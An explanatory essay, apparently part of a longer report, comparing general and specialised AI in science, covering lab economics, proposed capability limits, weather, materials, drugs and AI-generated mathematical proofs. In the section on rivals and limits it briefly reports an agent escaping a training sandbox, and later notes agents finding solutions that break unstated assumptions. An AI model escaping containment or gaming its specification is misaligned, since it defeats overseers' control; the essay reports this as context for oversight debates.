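General models bring in far more money than any safety-minded alternative. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). LawZero began in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors, which is roughly what Anthropic took in every four hours that quarter. Google's Gemini app gained 350 million monthly users in a year and passed a billion in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users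 in a year to pass 1bn*), while LawZero launched with no product.

The comparison is a little unfair, because a research group can test an idea for much less than it costs to serve millions of customers. It does show who can afford to train the largest models, but not that selling general AI is reliably profitable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes.) Without stock-based pay and some charitable charges, the company would have made a profit. Nolan also reports spending commitments of $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

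A company with commitments on that scale has little choice about what to sell. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions. An agent that works for hours earns more under this pricing than an assistant that answers one question, because it uses many more tokens, while a free protein database earns nothing however many scientists use it.

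Whether products pay for science or take resources from it depends a good deal on the company. Alphabet had $40.6 billion of operating income in the third quarter of 2026, and about half its revenue came from search and related advertising (Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026)). The same business paid for AlphaFold before Google had a chatbot product, so a profitable product can support narrow science without being a general AI product. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to draw on, and their investors would probably not have put as much money into protein research.

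General products also draw people and computing power away from science, and this is just as well documented. Jumper and Adler's move to Google's programming team took two scientists away from biology. Computing power is scarce, and a chip that serves customers can't run an experiment at the same time. The revenue figures don't show how much money reaches science. They show only that the companies could pay for a great deal of it, which is a weaker claim than the one their leaders make.

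In November 2022, Meta's protein team released predicted structures for more than 600 million proteins, mostly from microbes, using a language model trained on amino acid sequences. The same month, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers, and withdrew the public demo after three days because it produced confident-sounding nonsense with invented references. ChatGPT came out two weeks later. Meta laid off the protein team in 2023 as it turned to commercial AI, and in 2025 it reorganised its AI work around "personal superintelligence" for ordinary users. Former members of the protein team continued the research at a company they founded, EvolutionaryScale. It raised $142 million and in 2025 joined Biohub, a research institute that Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan fund with their Meta fortune.

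Investors will also fund narrow science when they expect it to lead to a drug. Isomorphic Labs raised $600 million in 2025, twenty times LawZero's launch funding. Fields with no such product, such as research on the neglected diseases for which Hassabis thinks AlphaFold is most useful, still depend on donors, governments or a rich parent company.

Agents could succeed commercially and still be a poor use of AI for society. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that companies have too much incentive to build machines that imitate people. A machine that replaces a worker weakens her bargaining power, but she shares in the gain from one that helps her do something new. Brynjolfsson imagines two firms that each use AI to make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and the other with none. The first firm and its staff owe payroll and income taxes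 that the second avoids, so the tax system favors the firm that replaced people.

Brynjolfsson also points out that most of the value created since ancient times came from goods that even kings did not have then, rather than from cheaper versions of old goods. AlphaFold fits this pattern, since no number of biologists could have worked out 200 million structures by hand. But a general AI system doing research could also produce things nobody had before, and a patient benefits from a new medicine however it was discovered. The trap seems a more serious objection to agents that do office work than to agents that do research.

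### Rivals, guardrails and shared limits

Bengio answers the commercial argument by arguing that a guardrail does not have to outcompete agents. A company would install it alongside an agent, perhaps because a regulator or an insurer insisted. It would also be much quicker than a human reviewer. If it took two seconds to check each of the 1,000 steps in the earlier example, the job would take about 67 minutes instead of 50 hours.

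The difficulty with a guardrail is its cost, because one as capable as the agent it checks could roughly double the computing bill if it ran on every step. LawZero also can't train such a model on $30 million, so it would have to adapt someone else's or persuade a large company to train one. It wouldn't have to compete for customers, but it would still need money and chips from companies that do.

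A company that accepts these disadvantages alone may fall behind. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). People who make this argument usually add that if American companies slow down together, Chinese ones will overtake them.

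China's emphasis on applied AI weakens that step somewhat. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 mostly aims to spread AI through industry, public services and science, and it sets no date for AGI. If Beijing cares more about using AI than about building the most capable model, American companies have more room to slow down than talk of a race implies. But applied AI can still be general. The plan aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and agents by 2027, and DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, says its goal is AGI. The plan is therefore some evidence against a state-led race to superintelligence, but it doesn't suggest that China would leave the market for general agents to others.

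On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that the leading labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI still calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The proposal would pace the development of general models, and OpenAI has not suggested replacing them with narrow ones.

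The proposed metric is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier (Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns from a huge body of text. If the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a lower number is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

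Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures even though they show competitors where the company stands. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for this and called perplexity a good candidate for one measure of intelligence. Perplexity has an advantage over limits on computing power because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

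Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He wants above all to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Kaplan calls the loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A company that reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models by putting more effort into that stage.

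Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models whose weights anyone can download, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose about half as fast at a fixed perplexity as at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve.

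More effort on reinforcement learning would be a serious problem for anyone worried about agents, because companies use the method to train models to complete long tasks, and Bengio's group blames it for much of the danger. A cap on perplexity alone could slow models' gains in general knowledge while encouraging companies to make them more agentic. The cap would not restrict AlphaFold or other systems that don't predict text, so it might make narrow scientific AI relatively more attractive, though neither company has given that as a reason for a cap.

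## What specialised and general AI have each contributed to science

Until 2026, nearly all of AI's well-known scientific results came from specialised systems, and the case for general AI relied on forecasts like Amodei's. General models have since solved many open problems in mathematics and computer science. But people have mostly used the two kinds of AI on different problems and have checked their results in very different ways.

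### Storms, plasma and crystals

After protein structure, specialised AI has its best-tested record in weather forecasting, where forecasts can be checked within days. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from decades of weather data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center, compared its 2026 forecasts up to 6 September with the paths the storms took. Five days ahead, the model's errors were up to 30% smaller than those of the center's official forecasts, according to Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*. On storm strength, the model was only as accurate as the center, and a method that blends several models and corrects their biases did best.

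Franklin's figures leave out the European forecasting centre's models, one of which predicted tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025. All the hurricanes in his sample were in the Pacific, because the Atlantic had none until October. For Isaias, the first Atlantic hurricane, DeepMind's model pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start, while conventional models first pointed towards Louisiana (Meszaros (2026), *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The hurricane center has used DeepMind's model in its own forecasts since 2025, so those forecasts are not independent of the model. Its forecasters also accept some extra error to avoid sharp changes every few hours, because officials plan evacuations around the forecast. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) puts the benefit at up to an extra day of warning and announces the model's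 open release.

In 2022 DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center published a narrow AI agent that controls a tokamak, a ring-shaped nuclear fusion machine that holds extremely hot, electrically charged gas (plasma) in a magnetic field. The agent learned in a simulator to adjust 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second. The researchers then ran it on a real tokamak in Lausanne, where instruments directly confirmed that it held the plasma in several different shapes, including two separate droplets at once. But each experiment lasted only a few seconds in a research machine that generates no power, and controlling the plasma is only one of the obstacles to a working power plant.

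Materials science is the most disputed part of the record. DeepMind trained its GNoME model on about 48,000 stable crystals already known from experiments or calculations. A crystal counts as stable if it could not lower its energy by breaking up into competing compounds. GNoME estimates the energy of proposed crystals, and researchers then check the promising ones with conventional quantum-mechanical calculations, which also provide more training data. *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (Kohli, 2026) describes the output as 2.2 million new materials, 380,000 of them stable enough to be potentially useful. More than 500 of these might conduct lithium ions in batteries. DeepMind equated the release with 800 years of scientific progress.

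In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of the predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known compounds, and some contained scarce radioactive elements. They also objected to the word "materials", which to them implies that a compound has been shown to do something useful. However, they thought the underlying method was sound.

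Laboratories have confirmed some of the list. DeepMind reported in its original 2023 paper that other groups had independently made 736 of the structures. This is good evidence that the stability predictions can be right, but 736 is about 0.2% of the 380,000, and those groups had not used GNoME to find them. The same year, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, with targets chosen partly from DeepMind's data. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. One reason was that the calculations give every atom a fixed place, while in a real sample similar atoms often swap places at random, so a "new" ordered crystal can turn out to be a known disordered one.

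Kohli accepts that laboratories still have to make and test the best candidates. It seems fairer to call GNoME's output a very large list of suggestions than 2.2 million discoveries.

### Drugs on their way to trials

Isomorphic Labs had no drug in human trials when it announced $5 billion of new funding on 17 November 2026. It reported positive preclinical results (from before any tests in people) in cancer and immune disease (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). Hassabis said the money would help in "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials". The company has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026)). Two of those rounds were the largest investments in any biotechnology company in 2026 (Jensen, *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* (2026)).

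Isomorphic Labs' models have improved in the meantime. In February, the company reported that its drug design engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult benchmark that tests how well models predict how small molecules fit into unfamiliar proteins. The engine also estimates how tightly a compound binds. The company reported these results itself, and a benchmark cannot show whether a drug works in patients.

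Other companies have got further, but no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration by October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest was zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because the company that discovered it combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

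The tracker also gives typical success rates for trials. About 70% of drugs pass the first phase, 33% of those pass the second, and 25% to 30% of those pass the third, so only 6% or 7% pass all three. Even if AI doubled that rate, confirming the improvement would take dozens of drugs and many years.

### The wave of mathematical proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. By its own count, it had fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), *On mass-produced math*). Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. A single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all the results, according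 to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

One of the Lean-checked proofs shows that the number of primes below x differs from the standard prediction by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16, that is about 10^14. The Riemann hypothesis, then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, would lower the figure to about 10^8. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought of such a result as "complete science fiction". Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with internal Claude models.

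In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the forum writer djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI succeeds mainly by searching for counterexamples.

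#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In late October, OpenAI published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) introduces the puzzle, which has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies every condition. Trying every possibility takes up to 2^n attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work.

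Better algorithms replace the 2 with a smaller number, but their running time still grows exponentially. The hypothesis was that, for some c greater than 1, every algorithm would need at least about c^n steps in the worst case. OpenAI's algorithm takes fewer than c^n steps for every such c, however close to 1, once n is large enough. An example of such slower growth is 2^√n, which increases by a factor of only about 1,000 when the number of variables goes from 100 to 400, while 2^n increases by a factor of 2^300.

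Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm, and those arguments have now lost their support. The refutation does not settle whether P equals NP, because an algorithm can beat c^n and still take more than polynomial time.

Lean confirmed the proof, but it cannot check whether the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Popular AI (2026) raised this point in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* the day after the announcement. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider checked the statement and found it correct. Its bound is weaker than the one in the paper but still refutes the hypothesis. Szeider's note, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, also shows that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms,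 so no computer will ever run the algorithm on an input large enough for it to help.

Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published a separate refutation whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found without human input.

#### The invariant subspace problem

Claude's best-known counterexample is in the study of operators, which generalise matrices to spaces with infinitely many dimensions. A matrix of complex numbers always maps at least one line through the origin into itself, but an operator on an infinite-dimensional space may not. For example, the operator that moves every entry of an infinite list one place to the right and puts a zero in front has no such line. It does map the set of lists that begin with zero into itself, so that set is an invariant subspace.

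For decades mathematicians asked whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space, the standard infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, has an invariant subspace other than zero alone and the whole space. Per Enflo had found operators without one in a more general kind of space. In 2023 he posted a paper arguing that Hilbert spaces have no such operators.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an exception. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers. Formal checking is especially valuable here because experts can take years to agree on an informal argument about a problem this old.

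#### What the proofs are worth

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the top prizes in mathematics, objected to this use of AI in September, before most of these results came out. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and his fellow medallists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that a solved problem is only a proxy for understanding and that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Mathematicians value hard problems partly for the ideas people develop while working on them.

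The first reactions to OpenAI's papers only partly support this objection. Leech and colleagues rate the prime-number proof low on originality because its main contribution is to make two existing methods work together, but they also found that another paper had already built on the proof. Roman Sauer found one of his own techniques in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions "deeply creative".

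The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) he expects some of the ideas to become useful once people understand them. He considers this a reason to keep human understanding central. The medallists' argument applies at least as strongly to specialised AI, because AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape without explaining how the chain folds, whereas a mathematician can read a proof and reuse its ideas.

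### Closer comparisons

The two kinds of AI have occasionally attempted similar tasks. In 2024, DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AlphaProof had trained on millions of problems in Lean. A year later, a version of DeepMind's general model Gemini overtook them by solving five of six, and an OpenAI model matched its score. But the general models were newer and faced different problems, and according to Kohli, the Gemini version used some findings from AlphaProof.

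Protein design is a less favourable case for general models. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs found evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*. But specialised models helped to supply the amino acid sequences and choose the candidates.

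In 2023, David Baker's group reported a 19% success rate across five targets with RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design system. The two results used different targets and binding tests, so they do not show that RFdiffusion is better. They suggest that a general model with specialised help has not yet clearly surpassed what a specialised one could do three years earlier. It is still impressive that a model trained for many other purposes comes this close.

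Comparing the two records as a whole is much harder. A computer can check a formal proof soon after somebody writes it, but checking a new crystal takes a laboratory and checking a new drug takes years of trials. This favours general models for now, because their best results are in mathematics, where checks are fastest. It also makes those results weaker evidence about other sciences. An open conjecture is a precise question, and Lean provides an exact test of the answer. Hassabis looks for similar conditions when he picks a problem for a specialised system. The proofs therefore don't show that general AI can do well where nobody has defined success.

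Costs are also hard to compare. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's October results took $100 to $1,000 of computing, though the prime-number result probably took far more. But OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems to get 372 results, so if failures cost as much as successes, each result cost about $1,000 to $11,000. Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI put the total token cost of those ten earlier results, from August, at about $2,000. These sums leave out the cost of training the model, which is probably far larger. DeepMind has not published budgets for AlphaFold or GNoME, and Isomorphic's $7.7 billion is what it has raised, not what it has spent on a particular drug.

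Other researchers have had since 2021 to find uses for AlphaFold, but only two months to find uses for OpenAI's October proofs. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean proofs "could have issues". Some of the 372 results may turn out to be very important, and a few more may need repairs.

### General models that use specialised tools

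AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a general model with an automatic check. A Gemini model proposes changes to a computer program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best-known solution in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Google also uses an algorithm AlphaEvolve found to schedule work in its data centres, which recovers about 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. People can inspect and test the winning program themselves, but someone first has to write an evaluator, so the method can't help with questions nobody knows how to score.

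Google's AI co-scientist uses several Gemini agents to read the literature, propose hypotheses, and criticise and rank one another's ideas. People then test the best ones in a laboratory. In one trial, the system took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species. José Penadés's group at Imperial College London had spent years establishing the same answer and had not yet published it. *New Scientist* later reported that an earlier paper from the group contained a key part of the idea, so the system may have connected known facts instead of guessing something wholly new, though that is still useful to a biologist.

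Kohli says that as such agents improve, scientists must specify their questions very precisely, or the agents find solutions that break unstated assumptions. Yudkowsky raised a more severe form of this problem in 2012, with the example of a patient who wanted a cheap way to get rid of a disease.

General models have also run physical experiments. In 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University published Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that planned two well-known types of chemical reaction and directed laboratory equipment to carry them out. The novelty was in the automation rather than the chemistry. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper way of making proteins outside living cells. The model designed batches of experiments, using the measurements from each batch to design the next. After some 36,000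 reactions, the cost had fallen by about 40%. This was a measured improvement to a useful process, although people had chosen the single numerical target in advance.

Anthropic sells general models for similar work. In October 2025 it launched Claude for Life Sciences, which connects Claude to research databases and laboratory record systems. Claude Science followed in 2026. The research scientists publish using these products will be much better evidence of their contribution to science than the launches are.

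Several startups want to build the whole loop of prediction and experiment themselves. Lila Sciences had raised about $550 million by late 2025 for what it calls AI science factories, where models choose experiments and automated laboratories carry them out. The company has reported new antibodies and catalysts but has not yet achieved its goal of a system that can work across all of science. Periodic Labs launched in 2025 with $300 million and hopes to discover, among other things, superconductors that work at higher temperatures. One of its founders, Ekin Dogus Cubuk, helped lead the GNoME project at DeepMind. Periodic's robots would add the step that GNoME lacked by making the predicted materials, measuring them and returning the results, including failures, to the model.
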